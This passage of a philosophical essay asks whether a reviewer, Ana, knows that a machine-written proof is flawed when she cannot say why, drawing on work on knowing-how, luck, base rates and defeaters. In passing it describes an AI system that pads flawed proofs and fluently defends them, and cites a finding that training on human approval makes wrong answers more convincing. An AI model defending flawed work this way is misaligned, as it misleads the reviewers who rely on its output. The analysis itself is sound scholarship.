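Ana doesn't have to state her grounds, but the third condition still excludes some true verdicts that a competent reader reaches. Suppose a sound but unusual step on page four makes her uneasy, so she concludes that the argument is flawed, but the only real flaw is on page nine, where nothing bothered her. Her competence may explain why she believes the argument is flawed, but it doesn't explain why that belief is true.

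A follower of Ryle can accept all this. As Longworth explains, Ryle took "know" to be a verb for a capacity to get things right. Someone with good eyesight can learn that a bus is coming by looking, even though her eyesight doesn't consist of facts about buses. Similarly, chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, can use an ability to learn that a chick is male. Anti-intellectualists deny that Ana's *skill* is knowledge of facts, but they can accept that using it gives her knowledge of a fact about this proof. Her colleague would therefore be mistaken to dismiss her verdict because he agrees with Ryle about knowing how.

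Virtue epistemologists still have to say what counts as a competence. They usually describe it as a disposition to form true beliefs, and Ben had one while the system padded its flawed proofs. If a reliable disposition were enough, then until the developer retrained the system, Ben knew that the long flawed proofs were flawed. Greco adds that the disposition must be stable and integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. This seems to exclude Ben, whose habit isn't connected with what he understands about proofs. It would include Ana if her unease changes with the mathematics. So the colleague still needs tests like the ones that separated Ana from Ben, but he doesn't need to begin by assuming that Ana knows.

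Skill in general isn't enough for knowledge either. Pavese notes that a baseball player can hit a home run skilfully even if he succeeds only one time in nine. But we wouldn't say someone knew a proof was flawed if she formed the belief in a way that usually leads to error. Ana could be an unusually skilled reviewer in a field where even the best reviewers are often wrong, and her individual verdicts might then not count as knowledge.

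Laurence BonJour objected to accounts of this kind with the example of a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to trust his gift. Sosa's distinction between two levels of knowledge offers a partial answer. According to Pavese, Sosa calls an apt belief "animal knowledge", while "reflective knowledge" also requires an apt belief that one's belief is apt. Ana may have only animal knowledge, because before anyone tests her she can't easily rule out that she is like Ben. If her colleague tests her and shows her the results, she may come to know that her sense of flaws is a competence. She still couldn't say what is wrong with the proof, but she would have a reason to trust her verdict.

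### Knowing that as an ability

Practicalism is Hetherington's view that knowing a fact is itself an ability. On this view, someone can know a fact while having only some of the abilities that make up knowing it, so one person can know a fact better than another person does.

If Ana knows that the proof is flawed, a colleague who has found the faulty step would know it better, because he could also answer the author's questions. Practicalists can use this case as a counterexample to Ryle's view that nobody can know a fact partly.

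But practicalism doesn't rescue the argument for heeding Ana. Even if all knowing that is knowing how, it doesn't follow that knowing how to spot flaws is knowing that this proof has one. Ana's general ability covers thousands of proofs, whereas knowing that this proof is flawed would be a much narrower ability. Practicalists also have to say where the narrower ability comes from, because somebody who guessed correctly by tossing a coin could also say that the proof was flawed and refuse to rely on it, but few people would say that he knew it was flawed.

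| View | Ana's skill | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectualism about knowing how | Includes knowing that a certain way is a way for her to spot flaws | Left open |
| Skill as a disposition to know | A disposition to form knowledge that guides her reviewing | Knowledge, if it comes from that disposition |
| Knowledge as success through competence | A competence that tends to give her true beliefs about proofs | Knowledge, if she is right because of the competence |
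| Ryle's view | An ability, not knowledge of facts | Can be knowledge, if she could tell and didn't guess |
| Practicalism | A broad ability to find flaws | Knowledge, if she has the narrower abilities that make up knowing this fact |

### What exactly Ana would know

Ana's colleague needs to know more exactly what she means by "something is wrong" before he can ask whether she knows it. Most long proofs contain something wrong if misprints count, but he wouldn't delay his work over a misprint. Her verdict is better stated as the claim that at least one step doesn't follow from what comes before it and that a routine correction wouldn't repair it. She isn't claiming that the theorem is false, since a true theorem can have a bad proof.

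This is a claim that there is *some* flaw, so Ana can know it without knowing of any particular step that it is the flaw. With K for "Ana knows that", the difference is between:

> K ∃*x*(*x* is a serious flaw in this proof)

and

> ∃*x* K(*x* is a serious flaw in this proof).

People often know that there is an error without knowing where it is. A bookkeeper whose columns don't balance knows that there is a mistake somewhere in the accounts. Or suppose a reader establishes that no step in a purported proof of Pythagoras's theorem depends on the surface being flat. The theorem is false for triangles drawn on a sphere, so she knows that some step must fail, even if she doesn't know which one.

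Ana's failure to point to a line therefore doesn't show that she lacks knowledge. But the bookkeeper and the reader can both say how they know, and she can't. Ryle gives an example closer to her case, in which a person may be "conscious that the furniture had been rearranged" without being able to say what has moved. Ryle says that "conscious" means much the same here as "realised" or "found out", but suggests that what the person has noticed is vague and therefore hard to put into words. He sees no need for a special faculty to explain it.

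The example makes it plausible that Ana could know something so general without being able to state a reason. But the visitor is comparing the room with how it was before, while Ana has never seen a correct version of this proof, and there may not be one. She can only compare it with other proofs, and an unusual proof can differ from all of them without being flawed.

A verdict this general is also easier to get right for the wrong reason. If Ana says only that the proof has a flaw somewhere, a flaw on page nine makes her right even if what bothered her was a sound step on page four. Her colleague could ask which half of the proof bothers her more, even if she feels she is guessing. If, over many proofs, she usually picks the half with the flaw, it becomes more likely that the flaws are what make her uneasy.

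### A hunch she doesn't endorse

Ana is sure that something is wrong, but another reviewer might feel the same unease and say he has no view on whether the proof is flawed. Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing it, so he may lack the belief he needs to know that the proof is flawed.

In 1966 Colin Radford argued that knowledge doesn't require this much conviction. He described Jean, a French Canadian who thinks he has never learned any English history. When pressed to answer questions about English monarchs, Jean gives what he takes to be guesses. He gets several dates right, including the year Elizabeth I died, because he once learned them, though he has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knew the date even though he didn't believe he had it right.

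One could reply that Jean does believe it without realising that he does. But even if Radford is right, the reviewer's case is different. Jean learned the date in an ordinary way, kept it in memory, and lost confidence in it only later. The reviewer never learned from anyone that this proof was flawed. If he knows it at all, he must have come to know it through the hunch he now disowns. Radford's example suggests that people can *keep* knowledge without confidence in it, but it doesn't show that they can *gain* knowledge that way.

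Some philosophers deny that knowing is a kind of believing. Longworth quotes Cook Wilson's remark that a man who knows something "does not believe at all what he knows", and shows that Ryle sharply distinguished knowledge from belief throughout his career. On their view, the reviewer's lack of belief wouldn't by itself prevent him from knowing that the argument is flawed. He would still need the capacity to get this right, and he may not have it if he can't distinguish his hunches from his passing moods.

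The reviewer's actions may be better evidence of his beliefs than his words. If he refuses to use the theorem in his own work, he seems to take the hunch seriously, but he may not believe that the proof is flawed. Someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance of a serious error might sensibly refuse too. Ana's distrust is also compatible with either view, since she told her colleague at first that she knew only that she wouldn't trust the proof. Her colleague should ask whether she thinks the proof is flawed or only that nobody has shown it to be sound. In the second case she has a reason to keep checking, but she isn't claiming to know of any flaw.

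### Knowing that it fails without knowing why

Suppose Ana does know that the proof is flawed. The author will want to know what to fix, her colleague will want to know whether a weaker version of the theorem holds, and both will want to know whether other proofs from the same system contain the same mistake. Ana can't help with any of this, because she doesn't understand *why* the proof fails. A chicken sexer's employer can sort chicks without knowing why one of them is male, but mathematicians usually read proofs to understand something.

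Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so is a form of know-how. Someone who understands why a proof fails can follow an explanation of the failure and give one in her own words. She can also infer from the reasons that the proof fails, and do the same for similar proofs. Suppose the author tells both Ana and the novice that the proof fails because the bound on page nine depends on the point. Both learn the same fact, but Ana can immediately say which later lemmas rely on the bound and which extra assumption would make it uniform, while the novice can only repeat what the author said.

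Emily Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities like these but denies that this makes understanding a kind of know-how. People who know an ordinary fact can also answer questions about it and draw conclusions from it. Someone who knows that the last train leaves at ten can work out that she will miss it if dinner ends at eleven. Sullivan argues that understanding involves abilities of this ordinary kind, unlike the practical abilities we associate with knowing how to swim. She could explain the difference between Ana and the novice by saying that Ana already knows many other facts about bounds and can combine them with what the author said.

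This is a good objection to any quick argument from "understanding involves abilities" to "understanding is know-how", but it less clearly explains what the novice lacks. Ana could tell him several of the facts she relies on, and he might still not see what follows for page eleven, just as Ryle's pupil couldn't see that the conclusion followed from his premises. Ryle wrote that "understanding is a part of knowing how". He was discussing how a spectator follows a game of chess or a reader follows an argument, but Ana seems to use much the same competence when she explains why an argument fails.

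If Hills is right, Ana may know the fact that matters most to her colleague, that the proof is flawed, but lack the know-how to explain the flaw, trace its consequences and repair it. Her colleague could send the proof back based on what she knows, but he couldn't tell the author what to change. On this view, it is misleading to say that Ana has know-how but lacks knowledge of facts.

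## Luck, base rates and counter-argument

Ana may be able to know that a proof is flawed without saying why, but that doesn't mean she knows it about this one. Even if she is skilled, most of her flags may be false alarms, and a correct flag may be correct by luck. The AI system may also answer her with a defence that she can't fault, which could give her good reason to doubt a correct verdict.

### How often a flag is right

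Suppose Ana does slightly worse with machine-written proofs than in the record imagined earlier. She flags 80% of the flawed proofs (her hit rate) and 10% of the sound ones (her false-alarm rate). To work out how often her flags are right, her colleague also needs the base rate, the share of the proofs she reviews that are flawed.

If 50 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, Ana flags 40 of the flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 40 of her 135 flags are right, or about 30%. If 500 are flawed, she flags 400 flawed proofs and 50 sound ones, so about 89% of her flags are right.

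| | 50 flawed in 1,000 | 500 flawed in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs she flags | 40 | 400 |
| Sound proofs she flags | 95 | 50 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 30% | 89% |
| Flawed proofs she passes | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the proofs she passes that are flawed | 1% | 18% |

With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the calculation is:

> share of flags that are right = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

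Ana's contribution is easier to see in odds. She flags flawed proofs at eight times the rate of sound ones, so her flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by eight. With 50 flawed proofs in 1,000, the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19. With 500, they rise from 1:1 to 8:1. The factor of eight, which measures her skill, is the same in both cases. Her unease may also feel the same, so she can't tell from it whether her flags are usually right or wrong.

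Base rates can differ this much in practice. In First Proof's June test, the editors rejected nineteen of thirty-nine machine-written solutions, which is close to the second case. In October the best system answered nine problems out of ten correctly. Ten problems are too few for a good estimate, but if one proof in ten were flawed, about 47% of Ana's flags would be right. As developers improve a system, more of her flags will be false alarms, and her colleague may wrongly conclude that she is getting worse. (She may also get worse, if the errors that remain are harder to sense. He could find out by planting errors and seeing how many she catches.)

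When only 50 proofs in 1,000 are flawed, if Ana believed that every proof that made her uneasy was flawed, she would be right about 40 proofs and wrong about 95. Since she would be wrong more than two times in three, it would be odd to say that she *knew* the 40 were flawed. Someone who explains knowledge as success through competence might reply that she is right about those 40 because she is good at spotting flawed proofs. But the same way of reading also produced the 95 false alarms, and nothing she is aware of distinguishes them from the 40.

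The degree of her unease might help her colleague judge whether a proof is flawed. Suppose she felt sure that something was wrong with 30 of the 40 flawed proofs and only 10 of the 95 sound ones. Then she would be right 75% of the time when she was sure and about 11% of the time when she was merely uneasy. She was sure about the dozen-page proof, so her colleague should look at her record for cases where she was sure.

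A high probability of being right still isn't enough for knowledge. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor, 2023) gives the standard example of someone who believes, because of the odds, that her lottery ticket will lose. Her belief is true and well supported, but most epistemologists deny that she knows it. Her odds of being right may be far better than Ana's. If Ana knows, it must be partly because of what made her uneasy about this proof.

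### When a doubtful verdict is worth an hour

Ana's colleague can decide what to do without first settling whether she knows the proof is flawed. Suppose a recheck takes one hour and always finds a serious flaw if there is one, while relying on a flawed proof wastes twenty hours. If there is a 30% chance of a flaw, ignoring Ana's flag will waste six hours on average, so he should recheck the proof. The recheck is worthwhile unless the chance of a flaw is below 5%.

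The benefit is clearer over all 1,000 proofs. If 50 are flawed, he loses 1,000 hours whether he rechecks every proof or none. If he rechecks only the 135 that Ana flags, he loses 335 hours: 135 on rechecking and 200 on the ten flawed proofs she missed. Her flags save him 665 hours, even though most of them are wrong.

When 500 of the proofs are flawed, her flags are usually right, but they don't help him choose what to recheck. Rechecking only the 450 proofs she flagged would take 450 hours, and he would lose another 2,000 hours to the flaws she missed. Rechecking everything would take 1,000 hours. It is worth spending an hour to recheck even a proof she passes, because 18% of those proofs are flawed.

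Ana's colleague initially expected a recheck to take a week. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the recheck is worthwhile if a missed flaw would waste more than about three and a third weeks of his time. If the recheck would find only half of the serious flaws, that threshold rises to nearly seven weeks. But if he rejected proofs outright whenever Ana's flags had a 30% chance of being right, most of the proofs he rejected would be sound.

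Someone who thinks people should act only on what they know can accept this reasoning. *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility* (Pavese, 2021) discusses Donald Davidson's example of a man who signs the top sheet of a stack of carbon paper, pressing hard but doubting that his signature will reach the last copy. If it does, he seems to have made all the copies intentionally. Pavese says that although the man didn't know he would succeed, he knew that success was likely enough. Ana's colleague can similarly know there is a 30% chance of a flaw. But the argument for heeding Ana was supposed to establish something stronger, that *she* knows something is wrong.

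### True beliefs that are lucky

In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which a justified true belief is not knowledge. In one, the president of a company tells Smith that Jones will get a job, and Smith has seen Jones put ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

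Ana would be in a similar position if a sound but unusual step on page four made her uneasy and the only flaw was on page nine. Philosophers sometimes call this intervening luck, because the belief rests on a mistake and an unrelated fact happens to make it true.

Environmental luck is different. Suppose a driver in a district full of convincing fake barns happens to look at the only real one. He sees it clearly, but he could easily have looked at a fake and believed it was a barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. Ernest Sosa thinks he does know, because he is right through his ability to recognise barns.

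Yuri Cath used luck to argue that knowing how differs from knowing that. In his example, Charlie knows almost nothing about light bulbs and looks up how to change one in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. He finds accurate instructions and understands them perfectly, but doesn't know that the disgruntled author filled the rest of the book with misleading ones. Charlie's belief that the method he read is a way for him to change a bulb seems too lucky to be knowledge, but Cath thinks Charlie now knows how to change one.

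Carter and Pritchard defend a narrower claim in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that intervening luck rules out both knowing how and knowing that, while environmental luck rules out only knowing that. They connect this to the idea that knowing how is a cognitive achievement, a success due mainly to the person's ability. If Charlie picks the one good manual from a shelf of fakes, he is lucky to have picked it, but he then changes the bulb at home by doing what he has learned to do.

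### When the sample happens to suit her

Suppose Ana is good at sensing errors about limits and bounds but never notices when a proof misquotes a theorem. The AI system makes both kinds of error equally often. By chance, every flawed proof she has reviewed so far had an error about limits or bounds, and she caught 80% of them. She would catch only 40% of all the system's errors.

Ana knows how to spot errors about limits and bounds. Carter and Pritchard's claim gives no reason to say that she knows how to spot the system's flawed reasoning in general and has merely been lucky in her surroundings. Charlie no longer needs luck once he has read the right page, because what he learned works on other bulbs, but Ana will do well only as long as misquoted theorems stay out of her pile.

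The luck matters more when she passes a proof than when she flags one. If she flags a proof because she senses a real error in a bound, it makes little difference that other proofs misquote theorems, since those would have led her to miss flaws, not to imagine them. If she passes a proof, she may be right that it is sound, but she would have passed it even if it had misquoted a theorem, so it is doubtful that she knows it is sound.

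One of Ana's flags would be lucky in the way the driver's belief is only if she were surrounded by sound proofs that seem flawed to her. Suppose the system writes many correct proofs in an odd style that makes her uneasy, and she happens to pick the one in which that style hides a real gap. Even if the gap is what bothers her, she could easily have flagged one of the sound proofs instead. Anyone who denies that the driver knows should also deny that Ana knows the proof is flawed, though on Sosa's view she might still know.

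Her colleague would also misjudge the odds. If 50 of 1,000 proofs are flawed and she catches 40% of them, she flags 20 flawed proofs and 95 sound ones, so only about 17% of her flags are right. Given the earlier costs, the flagged proofs are still worth rechecking. The share of flawed proofs among those she passes rises from about 1% to about 3%.

A sample like this is unlikely to arise by chance. If half of all flawed proofs misquote a theorem, the chance that ten in a row contain no misquotation is less than one in a thousand. But the way her colleague keeps records could easily produce the same sample. If neither Ana nor anyone else notices that a proof misquotes a theorem, he will record it as a sound proof that she was right to pass. Her hit rate would then look as good as if the system had never misquoted a theorem.

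### Replies to the argument from luck

If Charlie knows how to change a bulb but doesn't know that the method in the book is a way to change one, then knowing how to change a bulb isn't the same as knowing that fact. Intellectualists can explain why he seems to know how, or deny that he knows how.

Stanley tries the first approach, using an example in which a teacher gives each child in a class a note with the name of a city, and only one note says "Vienna". If each child believes that the city on their note is the capital of Austria, the child with the "Vienna" note seems to know what the capital is, though only by luck. So people may be willing to say that someone "knows" the answer to a question when the answer is merely correct. The same could be true of Charlie, in which case the example would show how people talk about answers in general, not something particular to knowing how. But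 if people say "knows what" and "knows how" this loosely, intellectualists can't assume that such sentences always report knowledge of a fact.

Pavese denies that lucky beliefs like these are enough for knowing how. Her example, which philosophers on both sides have used, is Bob, who learns to fly in a simulator. His instructor is an impostor who means to give him bad advice and has fitted the controls with a device that randomises what they do. By incompetence the impostor gives the right advice, and by chance the device has no effect. Cath thinks that Bob could go on to fly a real plane intentionally, and would therefore know how. Pavese argues that he couldn't:

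1. If someone does something intentionally, it is under their control.
2. If they succeed by too much luck, it isn't under their control.
3. If they act on a lucky belief about how to do it, they succeed by too much luck.
4. So nobody who acts on a lucky belief about how to do something does it intentionally.

To support the third claim, Pavese says that a success is too lucky if the person fails in many of the nearby situations where they try. An archer who knows how to shoot still sometimes misses because of a distraction or a gust of wind. Someone who acts on a lucky belief will also fail in the nearby situations where the belief is false.

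This works well for a belief such as Smith's, which would have been false if he had carried different coins. It is less convincing for Bob. He could easily have learned different advice, but the advice he did learn could not easily have been false, because planes would still fly the same way. Given what he learned, he seems no more likely to crash tomorrow than a pilot with an honest instructor. Carter and Shepherd reject this approach altogether. They review several theories on which control requires knowledge and conclude that none succeeds.

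The same distinction matters when Ana's colleague decides whether to trust her. Ana may have been lucky to learn to read proofs from the only careful teacher in a poor department. That luck gives him no reason to distrust her today if what she learned works on the proofs he gives her.

### Experiments on luck and knowing how

Philosophers disagree about Charlie and Bob, so some have asked larger numbers of people. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd recruited 582 participants for *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck* (2019), finding non-philosophers through an online platform and philosophers through blogs. Each participant read one of eight short stories. The researchers excluded 134 who failed comprehension questions or didn't finish, leaving 448. In one story Charlie takes the only reliable manual from a shelf of fakes, and in its control version every manual is reliable. Participants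 rated how far they agreed that he knew how to change a bulb, and that he knew the relevant fact, from 1 (strongest disagreement) to 7 (strongest agreement).

Participants agreed *more* that Charlie knew how when he was lucky, with an average of 5.80 against 4.93 in the control version. For knowing that, the averages were 5.34 in the lucky version and 5.83 in the control, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A second pair of stories gave the same pattern. When the researchers combined the two pairs, luck lowered agreement about knowing that by a small but statistically significant amount.

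Carter and Pritchard had expected luck to be compatible with knowing how, but not to raise people's ratings of it. Carter and colleagues call the increase almost inexplicable from an epistemological standpoint. One possible explanation is that the contrast with the fake manuals draws attention to the fact that Charlie ended up with the right instructions. If so, the ratings partly reflect how the stories direct attention, not just what people think about knowledge.

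Judgements about knowing that differed with philosophical training. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy gave the lucky characters an average of 4.40 and the others 5.85. Those with less training gave 5.78 and 5.87. The trained participants' answers fit Carter and Pritchard's view better, perhaps because they are better judges of knowledge or because they had learned what philosophers usually say about such cases. Still, the trained participants' average for the lucky characters was above the neutral point of 4.

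Pavese and colleagues found the opposite effect on knowing how. Their first experiment analysed answers from 478 people in the United States, on a scale from −50 to 50. In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He wrongly believes that Ed got it and that a certain email address is Ed's. In fact, Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In the control version, he is right about both. Two further experiments, with 157 and 159 people, concerned a man who wants to lose a lottery and a desert guide who heads for a mirage and happens to find water.

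| Story | Knows how: lucky | Knows how: control | Knows that: lucky | Knows that: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie's manual, 1 to 7 (Carter and colleagues) | 5.80 | 4.93 | 5.34 | 5.83 |
| Email and two similar stories, −50 to 50 (Pavese and colleagues) | 3.8 | 40.0 | −13.6 | 33.4 |
| Lottery, −50 to 50 (Pavese and colleagues) | −6.7 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 42.1 |
| Mirage, −50 to 50 (Pavese and colleagues) | −19.4 | 18.1 | −26.3 | 9.3 |

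These large differences count against the claim that knowing how tolerates every kind of luck. They don't refute Carter and Pritchard's narrower claim, because none of the three experiments used anything like a shelf of fake manuals. In the email and mirage stories, a false belief happens to lead to success. That is closer to intervening luck, which Carter and Pritchard agree rules out knowing how.

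The stories also concern knowing how to do one thing on one occasion, such as emailing whoever got this promotion. Alvin can hardly know how to do that without knowing facts about this promotion and this address. Ana knows how to spot flaws in many proofs, so she would still know how even if her verdict on one of them were lucky. The results are more relevant to whether she knows how to show her colleague what is wrong with *this* proof. If she picked the right page by luck, he might reasonably say that she didn't know how.

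### A defence that she can't fault

Suppose Ana is right that the dozen-page proof has a flaw, and the flaw is why she feels uneasy. She sends the proof back with a note that something is wrong, and the AI system returns four pages justifying each step and answering several objections a careful reader might raise. She reads them twice and can't find a mistake. She still feels uneasy, but she is no longer sure that the proof is flawed.

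The defence may be what epistemologists call a defeater, a consideration that removes someone's justification for a belief even if the belief is true. Carter and Navarro, in *The Defeasibility of Knowledge-How*, explain the main kinds with the example of a book that looks red. If someone you trust says that the book isn't red, you have a *rebutting* defeater, which is evidence that your belief is false. If they say that the room has red lighting, you have an *undercutting* defeater, which is a reason to distrust how you formed the belief. Either statement defeats your belief if you accept it, even if the person is lying. It also does so if you stubbornly ignore it, because you consider the person reliable and so ought to have doubts.

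Most of the system's defence rebuts Ana's verdict by arguing that the proof is sound. Undercutting her verdict is harder, since she hasn't given any grounds to attack. The system could only suggest what might have made her uneasy, such as unfamiliar notation. If she has reason to think this suggestion is right, she should trust her unease less, even if she has no new reason to think the proof is sound.

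On the usual view, then, Ana may have known on Monday that the proof was flawed and no longer know it on Tuesday, even though she was right all along. Refusing to listen to the defence wouldn't preserve her knowledge if she ought to take it seriously. But Pavese notes that epistemologists disagree about whether evidence about how someone formed a belief can so easily destroy their knowledge. If it can't, Ana might still know that the proof is flawed, even if it would be unreasonable for her to keep believing that it is.

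Further evidence can defeat a defeater. If her colleague then tells her that this system defends flawed proofs as fluently as sound ones, the four-page defence gives her little reason to change her mind. If she knew before, she may know again, though she still can't answer the defence.

### The grenade factory

Carter and Navarro argue that defeaters of this kind do not take away knowing how. In their example, María and a workmate make grenades during the Spanish Civil War. After years at the factory, they discover that they have followed the same ambiguous instructions in importantly different ways. Nobody at the factory can say who is right, and the grenades go to a distant front. The workmate's grenades in fact work and María's are all duds, but both women now have doubts.

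Carter and Navarro think the workmate no longer knows that her way is a way to make grenades, but still knows how to make them, since her grenades work as well as ever. They reach the same conclusion about a stubborn worker who dismisses the fact that a peer and a more experienced colleague both make grenades differently. They also reach it about workers who hear on a reliable radio station that their grenades failed in battle, when the duds came from another factory. If knowing how were knowledge of a fact about a way, these defeaters should remove both kinds of knowledge. Kearl (2023), in *Knowledge-how and the limits of defeat*, calls this view "separatism" because it treats the defeat of knowing how as an entirely separate matter. On this view, the workmate loses only her knowledge *that* she knows how.

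Pavese grants that the workmate loses knowledge of the fact, but denies that she simply keeps her know-how. Both sides link knowing how to do something with being able to do it intentionally. If someone now asks the workmate to make a grenade, she will be at a loss, and she will refuse to teach anyone else. If her employer forces her to repeat what she did before, she will make a working grenade, but not intentionally.

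The workmate still knows how to carry out a procedure that is in fact the procedure for making grenades, but she no longer knows how to do it *as* making grenades. Pavese compares her to Lois Lane, who may kiss Superman intentionally without intentionally kissing Clark Kent. Intellectualists can accept this description of the workmate, because what she knows how to do still matches what she knows about it. She still knows facts about how to carry out the procedure and has lost only the knowledge that it produces grenades.

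This is a good reply, but it is hard to reconcile with Pavese's treatment of the carbon copies. There, the man could act intentionally while doubting that he would succeed, as long as he knew that success was likely enough. The workmate could reasonably give her own method an even chance, which is better than many batters' odds of hitting a home run when they try. If that is likely enough, she still has the knowledge that intellectualists require and still knows how to make grenades. Pavese allows the standard to vary with the task, so she could say that making grenades requires better odds than baseball. But then whether the workmate knows how depends on where we set the standard, and the case is weaker evidence for either side.

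### What the defence does to her skill

The system's four pages are about one proof. They may remove Ana's knowledge that this proof is flawed, but they give her little reason to doubt that her way of reading is a way to spot flaws, since even good reviewers sometimes raise false alarms. So Carter and Navarro can agree with Pavese that Ana still knows how to spot flawed reasoning, even if she no longer knows that this proof is flawed.

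They would disagree if the system attacked her method, for example with convincing but misleading evidence that, like her office-mate Ben, she had only ever responded to length. Carter and Navarro would say that she still knew how to spot flaws but no longer knew that she did. Pavese could say that she still knew how to pick out the proofs that bother her, but no longer knew how to spot flaws as such. On either view, her colleague can ask her to set aside the proofs that bother her without asking her to call them flawed. If she does this as well as before, her flags are just as useful.

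Argument could also damage Ana's skill more directly. Carter and Navarro think that people lose know-how when they lose the relevant ability. They describe a gymnast whose idol unfairly criticises one of his routines. Whenever he thinks the idol is watching, he becomes so nervous that he forgets the steps, and he expects the idol to be at every important competition. They also mention the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who often threw wildly after he began to think about the mechanics of his throw. If Ana learned from the system's fluent replies to explain away every doubt before following it up, she would begin to miss flaws and so lose some of her know-how, whether or not the replies gave her good reasons for doubt.

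### When her record should outweigh the defence

The more often the system can produce a similar defence for a flawed proof, the less the defence should count. Suppose that when Ana flags a sound proof, the system always gives a defence she can't fault. A persuasive system also does this for 80% of the flawed proofs she flags, and a less persuasive one for 10%. Her colleague can then work out how likely a flagged proof is to be flawed when Ana can't fault the defence.

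| Chance of a flaw after an unanswered defence | Persuasive system | Less persuasive system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flawed in 1,000 | 32 of 127, or 25% | 4 of 99, or 4% |
| 500 flawed in 1,000 | 320 of 370, or 86% | 40 of 90, or 44% |

With the persuasive system, Ana's failure to answer the defence lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 25%, or from 89% to 86%, so her colleague should still act on her flag. With the less persuasive system, an unanswered defence is strong evidence that the proof is sound. In the first row, it brings the chance of a flaw below 5%, so he no longer needs to recheck under the earlier assumptions. A system that is better at arguing therefore gives him less reason to dismiss her flag when she can't answer it, unless it is worse at defending flawed proofs than sound ones. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing,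 which is one reason not to assume this exception applies.

He may not know how often the system can defend a flawed proof this well, but he could find out from Ana's record. He should look for earlier cases in which she flagged a proof from this system, read a defence she couldn't fault, and remained uneasy. If a third reviewer later found serious flaws in most of those proofs, he should side with her again. Her record on proofs that nobody defended is less useful, because it doesn't show whether her unease is still evidence of a flaw after she has read a good argument for the proof.

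Ana's record should count for less if the defence adds mathematics that someone else can check. Suppose the four pages contain a new lemma that fills a gap on page nine. Another specialist can check the lemma without knowing anything about Ana or how persuasive the system is. If the lemma holds and the gap was the only flaw, the repaired proof is sound, and Ana was still right about the original.
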